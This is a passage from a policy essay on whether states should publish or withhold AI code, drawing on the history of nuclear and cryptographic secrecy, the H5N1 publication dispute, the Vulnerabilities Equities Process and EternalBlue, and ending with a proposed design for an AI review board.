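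Secrecy also left military planners poorly informed. A January 1946 plan called for attacking 17 Soviet cities with 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff officially complained that Groves was denying them intelligence, which makes this the best evidence for the claim that secrecy damages deliberation. But the secrecy was inside government, and an agency could avoid much of the harm by telling its own planners how well its software works.

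The historian Alex Wellerstein partly supports these arguments, but he is wary of stories in which one scientist changes history. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he calls Szilard's campaign a modest success and thinks its main effect was to create institutions. Scientists' individual silence led to review by journals, then to secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943 to military secrecy. Most of the people who built this system expected it to end soon after the war. Wellerstein also cites a September 1945 memorandum in which Bush warned President Truman that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists.

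Weart is more favourable to secrecy. He regards the review of 1940 as proof that scientists can censor themselves when the circumstances are deadly enough, and that starting late may be far better than never starting. The two historians agree on most of the events but differ over whether to judge the scheme by the results it protected in wartime or by the permanent system that grew out of it.

### How far AI resembles the bomb

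*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz reasonably argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts and warnings as well as policies to copy. But she selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so their number shows that the analogy is popular but not that it is sound.

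Nuclear fission differs from AI code most in how much a thief still has to do after stealing the secret. Szilard (October 1939) estimated in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* that a single test of a chain reaction might need 100 tonnes of graphite and 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide. By Ord's figures, about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went on the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, and only about 8% on scientific work. Uranium that the Soviets captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year, which is roughly the lower estimate of the time they saved through all their spying. According to CERN Courier, project scientists in Chicago tried to convince policymakers that the ideas would get out, and that many countries could build bombs if they could obtain the material.

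AI has no exact equivalent of uranium. For the largest models, the closest is the computing power needed for training, but a rival who steals the weights already has what that computing power produced, just as a spy who stole plutonium would not have to make it. For a small program such as the vehicle recogniser, the closest equivalent is the labelled pictures.

Secrecy also depends on how many groups can do the work. Szilard needed the agreement of a few dozen physicists at most, and still failed because one team refused. Companies, universities and governments in many countries now work on AI, and researchers can post a paper online without asking an editor, so a scheme like Breit's would have no single office to work through. Such a scheme might still succeed for a narrow military problem, such as finding lorries under a particular netting, if only two or three laboratories have the pictures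 needed to study it.

Civilian and military work overlapped in 1940 too, since a reactor that generates power also makes plutonium. But no industry yet depended on reactors, so delaying a paper on graphite did little harm except to a few physicists' careers. AI is already in use across the economy, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and withholding a general method would slow hospitals and weather forecasters as well as armies. Reviewers would also struggle to know which papers to withhold. Even though McMillan and Abelson were experts, they missed the military use of their own discovery. Someone reviewing a new method for reading X-rays would have to judge whether it also made a vehicle recogniser harder to fool.

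## What does the dispute over cryptography show?

Cryptography is a closer precedent for AI code than fission, because someone who learns a new way to encrypt messages needs little more than a computer to use it, while a spy who learned how a reactor worked still had to find uranium. From the 1970s, GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its American counterpart, the NSA, kept their methods secret while a growing number of academics and companies worked on the same problems. Some of those secrets have since come out, so both the secret and the public discoveries can now be dated.

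### How public-key encryption works

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages normally needed the same key, a secret number that both locked and unlocked the text. They had to deliver this key beforehand, perhaps by courier, and an army with thousands of radios had to make many such deliveries. Public-key encryption removes the need to deliver a secret key. The recipient can publish a key that locks messages and keep secret a different key that unlocks them. Alternatively, two people can agree on a shared key in the open, and an eavesdropper who hears the whole exchange can't work it out.

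Suppose two officers agree publicly on the numbers 5 and 23. One picks a secret number, 3, calculates 5³ = 125, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. The other picks 5, calculates 5⁵ = 3,125, and sends the remainder, 20. The first officer then raises 20 to the power of 3, the second raises 10 to the power of 5, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 19, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 10 and 20, but doesn't know either secret number. He could find them by trial and error with numbers this small, but nobody has published a way to do it in a useful time on ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

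### GCHQ's secret discoveries

James Ellis of GCHQ proposed what he called "non-secret encryption" in January 1970. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces the idea to a wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who had suggested that the recipient of a signal could drown it in noise. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient knew what noise he had added and could subtract it. Ellis realised that if the recipient took part in the encryption, the sender would not need a secret key.

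Ellis did not have a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, which relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. In autumn 1974, Malcolm Williamson worked out the key exchange that the two officers above used.

Academics then made the same discoveries without knowing about GCHQ's. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed public-key encryption in January 1976 and published the key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA after their initials.

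GCHQ made little use of its lead. According to Cocks's 2008 slides from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the agency looked into building a system but found 1970s technology "not up to the job". It also worried about authentication, or how users can be sure whose key they have. Ellis found a solution in Diffie and Hellman's first paper, according to the slides, so the secret group learned from the public one despite a six-year start. When the two men met in 1982, Ellis told Diffie "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. The American Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* describes Diffie and Hellman's ideas as the foundation of most internet security protocols in regular use.

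GCHQ disclosed its discoveries in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. It kept his two original papers classified until March 2016, as The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reported. The main ideas had been public for 40 years by then, and it is hard to see what GCHQ protected by keeping the papers secret for nearly two more decades.

### A secret way of attacking ciphers

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its computer. IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but kept the reasons for its design secret, because they would have revealed a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis.

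DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds and mixes in part of the key each time. The attacker has the target's machine encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. Mixing in the key flips the same digits in both, so the difference between them survives. For example, 1011 and 1001 differ only in the third digit. If the key flips the two middle digits of each, they become 1101 and 1111, which still differ only in the third digit. So the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key, until it reaches one of the tables the cipher uses to replace one group of digits with another. If a table turns a particular difference into the same result too often, the attacker can compare many pairs of messages and work out the key.

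Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew about this attack, differential cryptanalysis, by 1974. They designed the cipher's tables so that, of the 32 pairs of inputs with any given difference, no more than eight would produce the same output difference. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their reasoning secret because the attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries.

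Outsiders found the method between 1988 and 1990. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988 against FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had been working on it since 1988 and soon published several papers. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes their attack, which breaks an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. But IBM's precautions had worked for the full 16-round version. Attacking it takes about 160 trillion chosen messages, by Coppersmith's account of Biham and Shamir's later work, and the attacker must get the target's own machine to encrypt them.

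Public sources do not show how many foreign messages the United States read because it kept the method secret. Some of the harms of secrecy are easier to identify. NTT was designing ciphers for civilian use while the United States withheld a method that could break early versions of them. Many people also suspected that the NSA had put a hidden weakness in DES, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* describes an investigation into whether the agency had interfered improperly. The suspicion was reasonable, since the NSA had pressed for a 48-bit key, which is much easier to guess than the 56-bit key it settled for. Coppersmith published his explanation to dispel this suspicion. He was defending his own work, but the attack's poor results against DES support him.

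### How long outsiders took to catch up

| Discovery | In secret | In public | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | January 1976 | 6 years |
| Method based on prime numbers | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Autumn 1974 | November 1976 | About 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |

Counting den Boer's partial discovery would shorten the last interval to 14 years. The first three rows count as one case, because each step made the next easier, both at GCHQ and outside it. That leaves two cases of independent rediscovery, with intervals of six and 16 years. The average is 11 years, but it would be a mistake to apply that figure to anything else.

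Both secrets in the table eventually came out. The table would not include something an agency found in 1974 that nobody else has found since, and leaving out such cases makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. The starting dates could also be wrong, since another agency might have made either discovery earlier and never said so.

The intervals also depended on how many outsiders were looking. Very few people outside government worked on ciphers in 1970. Once the public field had grown, several researchers reached differential cryptanalysis within about two years of one another. AI has far more researchers than cryptography had then, so a general AI method would probably stay secret for less time. We can't estimate how much less from these two cases.

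### The NSA and the academics

The NSA had once employed nearly everyone who understood cryptography, and its difficulty after 1976 was that it no longer did. Mitchel Wallerstein describes the dispute in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), written for the US National Academy of Sciences. The agency feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or notice the weaknesses in their own. It also worried about the security of American codes, because armies keep encryption machines for decades and some in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War.

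In 1977 Joseph Meyer warned the IEEE, a society of engineers, that papers at an upcoming conference might break the arms export law that Bernstein later challenged. Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The papers included work by Hellman and other Stanford researchers, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The conference went ahead, although professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. The government took no action, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

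George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, met more formal opposition. His university applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977, and six months later he received a secrecy order that gave no reasons, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a secrecy order too, for a cheap voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders in 1978 after public protests.

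The NSA also tried to influence grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American basic research, had agreed to show it proposals on cryptography but would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Adleman and Rivest, saying that publication of the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask it for money instead. The NSF funded both men. It first required Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same terms and negotiated different wording. (NSDD-189, which limited controls on such research, was still some years away.)

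### The voluntary review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making every author submit papers to the agency but rejected the idea, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

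In 1981 the group proposed a voluntary system, in which neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and the agency would promptly return it with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could clearly separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

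By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, both of which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. The field was producing fewer than 100 papers a year, so the agency evidently saw a substantial share of them. The figures suggest that this kind of review does little to slow research, but they are poor evidence that it stops dangerous papers, because an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit to the NSA. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" might be in print before it could react. The law article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* concluded that the system had failed and called for legislation.

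Wallerstein doubted that other fields could easily copy the scheme. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and few papers caused problems. The NSA also used ciphers itself and could tell which papers mattered. No single agency knows AI that well, and 46 papers would be a tiny part of AI research.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In 1992 the American company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls. The government feared that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps, and in April 1993 it offered an alternative, the Clipper chip. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher, but also sent a copy of each call's key in a form that the government could unlock. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock the key, and would release the halves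 for an authorised wiretap.

The government had two reasons to keep the Skipjack cipher secret. Manufacturers who knew the design could build devices that used the cipher without the escrow feature, and publication would have revealed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information. But buyers had little reason to trust a secret cipher from an agency whose work includes eavesdropping. The government therefore invited outside experts to examine it, on condition that they obtained clearances and did not reveal how it worked. Five accepted and six declined.

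### What the cleared experts examined

Brickell, Denning and colleagues published their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* on 28 July 1993, five weeks after their first meeting. The designer of Skipjack, an NSA cipher, had explained every feature to them, and they had run tests on an NSA supercomputer. They looked for patterns in the output and for keys that made the cipher weak, and they tried differential cryptanalysis, which was public by then. They admitted that a full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so they relied mainly on checking how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher.

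They concluded that if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as trying every DES key did in 1993, because Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES (24 × 1.5 = 36). They saw no significant risk of an attack quicker than trying every key, and they found that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

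The reviewers were not entirely independent. One worked for AT&T, which was selling a Clipper telephone; another worked at a government nuclear weapons laboratory; and a third had helped IBM design DES. But later events supported their answer to the question they examined.

The President had asked only for a review of the cipher. The five reviewers thought this was too narrow, because the security of a call depended on the whole system, so they extended their work to the escrow arrangements. Parts of those were still being designed, so the reviewers left them for a later report.

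### What Blaze found from outside

The flaw was in the escrow system. Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T, had no clearance and did not know how Skipjack worked. The NSA gave him sample cards with a version of the chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls testing how the chip made users send the copy of the key. The check was so weak that someone could build a device that used Skipjack and worked with ordinary Clipper devices, but whose calls the government could not unlock.

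The New York Times put the story on its front page in 1994. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had organised the expert review, replied in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) that the system still met its "basic design objective". That was true for users who did not modify their devices, but criminals had good reason to do so. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without him, because the store of keys was an attractive target and people would not pay for a special chip once software could encrypt for almost nothing.

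The five experts found no way to break the cipher despite having full access to it, while Blaze found a serious fault in the system around it using only a sealed card. This suggests that the scope of a review can matter more than how many secrets the reviewers may see. Blaze's kind of access was not necessarily better, since he could not have assessed Skipjack with it. For an air force's vehicle recogniser, a closed review of the model alone could miss a fault in the software that passes its warnings to officers.

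### What happened after publication

The Pentagon used the Skipjack cipher in Fortezza, a plug-in security card. The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998 because the Pentagon wanted companies to make compatible software and smart cards, according to the Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998). A tamper-resistant chip can hide a cipher, but anyone able to take apart an ordinary program can recover the cipher from it. Schneier wrote in *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) that declassification was the only way the NSA could get Fortezza in software.

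The design went online on 24 June. A day later, after several hours' work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) reported in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* that they could break a version with 16 of the design's 32 rounds faster than by trying every key. They suspected that the cipher lacked a large safety margin.

Doubts about Skipjack's safety margin proved justified. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds that takes about a quarter of the work of trying every key (2⁷⁸ steps against 2⁸⁰). Removing three of the cipher's 320 simplest operations also made it breakable in seconds on a personal computer. But the researchers did not break the full cipher, so the closed review's 1993 conclusions held. The reviewers had reported that Skipjack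 was strong, but not how small a change would make it weak. They may not have been able to tell, because the 31-round attack used a new technique that discards every key leading to an impossible result.

Open reviewers made mistakes too. In 2001 another researcher found that some of a rival group's attacks on Skipjack did not work as described. He could check them because both the cipher and the attacks were public. Biham and his colleagues also used their technique to improve the best known attacks on two other ciphers, so what outsiders learned from the NSA's formerly secret design applied beyond Skipjack.

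### Where the comparison with AI fails

Designers build a good cipher to stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. Users need to keep only the key secret, and they can change it if it leaks. A capable AI model has no such key. Anyone who has the weights of a model that writes cyberweapons can use it, and the developer can't make that copy harmless by changing a key. The fact that Skipjack remained secure after publication is therefore good evidence for publishing things designed to withstand publication, but weak evidence for publishing powerful models.

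Differential cryptanalysis is closer to such a model, since it helped whoever knew it to attack other people's systems. The government also feared that anyone with Skipjack's design would build devices without escrow, much as a developer who publishes an AI model's weights has to expect that somebody will remove its safeguards.

Reviewers of AI also lack the clear standard of failure that cryptographers have. A cipher fails if someone can find the key with less work than trying every possibility, and anyone who claims to have done so can show the calculation. Reviewers have no equivalent test for whether a vehicle recogniser fails if it mistakes one bus in fifty for a lorry, or whether a language model fails if it sometimes gives dangerous advice. Five experts reached a firm verdict on Skipjack in five weeks partly because their question was unusually precise.

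The rediscovery intervals apply to ideas, not to trained models. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman did not need an expensive computer to rediscover Cocks's result. An outsider who rediscovers a secret method for training a large model still has to train one, so outsiders could lack comparable weights long after the method became widely known.

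## What do the reviews of pathogen research and software flaws show?

Gregory Breit's review of fission papers and the NSA's review of cryptography papers both relied on authors to cooperate. The US government now has more formal procedures for experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous and for software flaws unknown to the software's maker. In both, a board weighs the benefits and harms of disclosure case by case. Some writers on AI have proposed similar boards.

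### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that does not spread easily between people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though mild cases may have gone unrecorded. That year two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, showed that genetic changes could let forms of the virus pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Their results suggested that H5N1 might evolve to cause a human pandemic, although ferret experiments cannot prove that it would.

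The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had helped pay for both studies. In October 2011 the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists and security specialists, to review the papers, which had already been submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that on 20 December the board said the journals could publish the general conclusions, but not the details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

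Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* gives two reasons for this advice. The board feared a bioterror attack, and it expected publication to draw more laboratories into the work, which would make an accidental release more likely. Redaction would have reduced the risk of an accidental release only if it also discouraged legitimate laboratories.

### Why selective sharing proved hard

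The government hoped to send the missing details privately to people who needed them. The board had no power to stop publication. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who asked, according to a statement reprinted in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*.

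Nobody produced a workable plan in time. Someone would have had to choose the recipients, and flu laboratories in many countries had a good claim to be among them. Some of those countries had supplied virus samples and expected to share in what researchers learned from them. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) lists an official statement in which the World Health Organization warned that the new research could undermine its 2011 agreement on pandemic flu.

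The law also made private sharing harder than publication. Export rules exempted published research, but emailing unpublished details to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. People could also have requested copies held by federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. An agency that wants to show AI code to ten foreign universities could face the same export problem.

### Why the board reversed itself

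The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to examine revised versions of both papers, according to NSABB (2012). It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers contained no information that would immediately enable misuse. Members had also heard evidence that knowing the genetic changes could help countries watch for dangerous strains. By then, Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die, so his virus looked less deadly than early reports had suggested.

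The lack of a way to share the details privately probably influenced the vote too, because the board had to choose between telling everyone and leaving many flu laboratories uninformed. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had chosen the meeting's agenda and speakers to favour publication. He had an interest in the argument, but he was pointing to a real weakness. NIH had funded the research and ran the board's office, so even a panel of outsiders depended on an interested agency for much of its evidence.

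*Nature* published one paper in May and *Science* the other in June, after the Dutch government had granted Fouchier an export licence that it insisted he needed. The dispute began too late for anyone to consider simpler options. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in September 2011, before the board saw either paper. NIH could have asked what it would do with a successful result before funding the experiment.

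### US pathogen policy from 2012 to 2026

The government published its first rules for reviewing such research the day before the board's reversal, and added others in 2014 and 2017. A 2024 policy combined them and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. His order also suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous.

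The White House missed its deadline for the replacement policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy came out on 28 July 2026, nearly 11 months late, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work that seeks, achieves or substantially risks outcomes such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and that could seriously harm society. If a project only has the potential to do this, the agency may fund it after a review:

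1. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project might qualify. If it might, the scientist and a committee at the institution make a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
2. If the agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
3. A single national board reviews both and sends the agency a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. Urgent cases have a 30-day limit.
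4. If the agency funds the work, the institution's committee checks it at least once a year. Scientists must stop and report within 24 hours if the work may have crossed the line.

The national board is less independent than the policy suggests by calling it an "independent third-party review body". Federal funding agencies set it up, officials sit on it alongside other experts, and the funding agency still makes the decision. But the board must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly on its recommendations each year. It may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say their work is harmless, which is a practical way to check many projects without reading them all.

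The policy now focuses more on funding than on publication. Journals "could consider" stricter review of risky manuscripts, but the policy doesn't require it. Research done only on computers is mostly exempt, including work that uses software to design new biological agents. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the government will monitor AI in biology without banning its use in hazardous projects. A federal laboratory could therefore train a virus-designing model without going to the board. The board would become involved only when someone proposed to make one of the viruses. The old suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and the new reviews are in place.

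### How agencies decide whether to report a software flaw

The NSA and other U.S. agencies look for software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. An agency that finds one can report it, so that the maker can repair it for everyone, or keep it secret, so that U.S. spies can use it to enter foreign computers. But criminals and foreign spies may also find a flaw that is kept secret. Since 2010 the U.S. government has used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to report a flaw. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the process works.

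An agency that knows of a flaw submits a description and recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, has one business day to tell the other members, and they have five to respond. Ten departments and agencies are members under the 2017 charter, including the CIA and the departments of Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. If the members can't agree, they vote, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.

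Members consider four kinds of interest:

- Defence: how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a repair.
- Intelligence, policing and military operations: what the flaw makes possible, and whether the agency has another way to do it.
- Commerce: what would happen to American companies if people learned that the government had known.
- Foreign relations: how allies and other countries would react.

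The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. After a decision to disclose, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision every year, or within one business day if it learns that somebody else is exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a middle course, such as warning selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

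Agencies may withhold a flaw from the board's review if they bought it under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms. They must tell the board's chair about these flaws and tell the members how many there are. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers has good reason to insist on such an agreement, and flaws sold to several customers are the ones that others are most likely to have.

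### What the published figures reveal

Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but they gave no totals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The intelligence agencies don't know how many of the disclosed flaws the makers fixed, because they don't collect that information.

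The count can't confirm the 90% claim because it leaves out the flaws the government kept secret. If the government disclosed exactly 90% of that year's new submissions, it would have reviewed about 32 and kept about three. At that rate, the ten older flaws would equal more than three years of withheld flaws. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or it may have kept more in earlier years than the claim suggests.

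The ten older flaws made up about a quarter of the disclosures, which is good evidence that regular reconsideration changes decisions. It is weaker evidence that decisions change soon enough, because the report does not state how long the board had kept those flaws secret or whether it disclosed them only after a rival had found them.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in how Microsoft Windows shares files. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking NSA tools. The agency warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later.

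In May 2017 attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue, among other methods, to spread NotPetya, which hit Ukraine first and then companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

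The NSA's secrecy caused only part of this damage. Microsoft had released a patch two months before WannaCry struck, and victims had not installed it. But if the agency had reported the flaw five years earlier, far more of the computers in use in 2017 would have had the patch. The public can't weigh the harm from this delay against the intelligence the NSA gained, because that intelligence is still secret.

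The case is a poor test of the VEP as written. The process existed on paper from 2010, but Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that until 2013 only the NSA reviewed flaws, using its own internal procedure. If the Post's account is right, the agency began using EternalBlue during that period. The leak did lead to more openness. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that demands for transparency grew stronger after the Shadow Brokers' leak, and the government published a new charter in November 2017.

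### What a board for state AI code would need

| | H5N1 review, 2011–12 | Pathogen policy of 2026 | VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review begins | With papers already at journals | Before funding | After an agency has the flaw |
| Members | Outside experts | Officials and other experts | Officials only |
| Final decision | Authors and journals | Funding agency | Board, with an appeal inside government |
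| Later checks | Second meeting on revised papers | At least yearly | At least yearly for flaws it keeps |
| Public reporting | Recommendations and reasons | Yearly report on recommendations | Yearly count of disclosures |

An AI board would do best to start its review before a project begins, as reviews under the 2026 pathogen policy do. The Pentagon's prepublication review happens after the code is finished, when a team may have already trained its only set of weights on secret images or signed away the right to publish. At the planning stage, a board could still ask for the separate modules and public-data weights that make partial release possible. It would have to review the project again at the end, because nobody can fully predict what a model will be able to do.

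Officials who want to use a program should not be the only people judging whether to publish it. The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process includes agencies with defensive and commercial interests, but nobody from outside government. A board reviewing AI code could also include cleared university researchers and someone from a civilian agency that would reuse the code. It should have its own staff, so that the agency under review doesn't choose the evidence the board sees.

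The VEP's exemption for non-disclosure agreements would be much more damaging in an AI procedure, because contractors write a lot of state-developed AI and an agency could avoid review by signing such an agreement with them. A board may have to respect a contractor's rights when it decides on publication, but those rights don't justify hiding the program from the board.

Decisions to withhold code need an expiry date, because outsiders can develop the same code independently, and keeping it secret may then deprive the public of it for no benefit. How often to review these decisions depends on how fast outsiders are catching up. A 2017 RAND study of one collection of software flaws estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year. At that rate, a yearly review would miss little. If outsiders found 5.7% a month, they would find about half within a year (1 − 0.943^12), before the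 next review.

AI tools that find software flaws are already raising the rediscovery rate, according to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, partly because it sees more models finding the same flaws. Anthropic sells such models and the article gives no rediscovery rate, so this evidence is only suggestive. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) also argues that the large number of flaws found by AI requires changes to the VEP. A board could review secret AI code every year, and sooner if outsiders publish something comparable or a thief obtains a copy.

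The yearly report should give how many programs the board reviewed, published, withheld and exempted, and how long it has withheld each group. The VEP's 39 disclosures mean little without those other numbers.

### Who has proposed review for AI, and the objections

Most proposals concern companies and universities. In 2018 Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors suggested in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers assess risks before publishing in areas of special concern. In 2022 Percy Liang and three Stanford colleagues proposed a review board to advise developers on releasing large models. Stanford's AI institute has also tried reviewing projects before they start, withholding grant money until applicants had discussed their work's possible harms with a panel. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, and 58% of the applicants surveyed said it had influenced their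 project's design. This result is encouraging but self-reported, and the panel did not decide what applicants could publish.

The government has begun a voluntary review of private models. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes Trump's order of June 2026, under which officials use classified tests to set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A board could apply the same threshold to the government's own models. This would give it a clearer standard than "identifiable risk", but only for hacking.

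Critics of AI review object that boards can't define dangerous research, would delay harmless work and can't stop people abroad from publishing the same ideas. Defining dangerous research is a serious problem, because a new training method may have thousands of uses, and the NSABB reversed itself within four months over just two papers about one virus. Delay matters less if a board reviews only programs with a plausible military or other dangerous use and sets deadlines. Publication abroad limits what secrecy can achieve, but when it reduces the added risk of releasing code, it also gives the board a reason to release that code.

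Two objections to reviewing private work largely disappear when a state reviews its own code, because it already has the power to withhold what its officials write and doesn't have to censor anyone outside government. But officials still risk more by publishing than by withholding, and a charter that favours disclosure would not change that. It would help more to make code public after a fixed period unless the board votes again to keep it secret, because officials would then have to act to prolong the secrecy.

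## Does hiding code protect the systems that run it?

A board that reviews state code has to judge whether secrecy would protect anything. With most government software, the bigger worry is that somebody will use the code to break into the service that runs it, rather than copy the program. In spring 2026 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, decided that AI had made this danger serious enough to justify hiding most of its public code. Little of that code was AI software, but the case shows how AI can change a state's decision about what to publish.

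### Kerckhoffs's principle and the attacker's time

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist, published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that an army should come to no harm if the enemy got hold of the system. Engineers now call this Kerckhoffs's principle and take it to mean that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The principle is practical because an army can change a key in minutes but may need years to replace its machines.

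On a hospital's booking website, the source code is the design, and the passwords and access credentials are the keys. If the site meets the principle, publishing its code does no harm. Critics call relying on a hidden design "security through obscurity".

But the principle is a design goal that many real systems don't meet. If the booking site's developers overlooked a flaw, the source code may help an attacker find it sooner. The principle also doesn't require publication. The security of the NSA's Skipjack cipher did not depend on secrecy, but the agency still kept the cipher secret for years.

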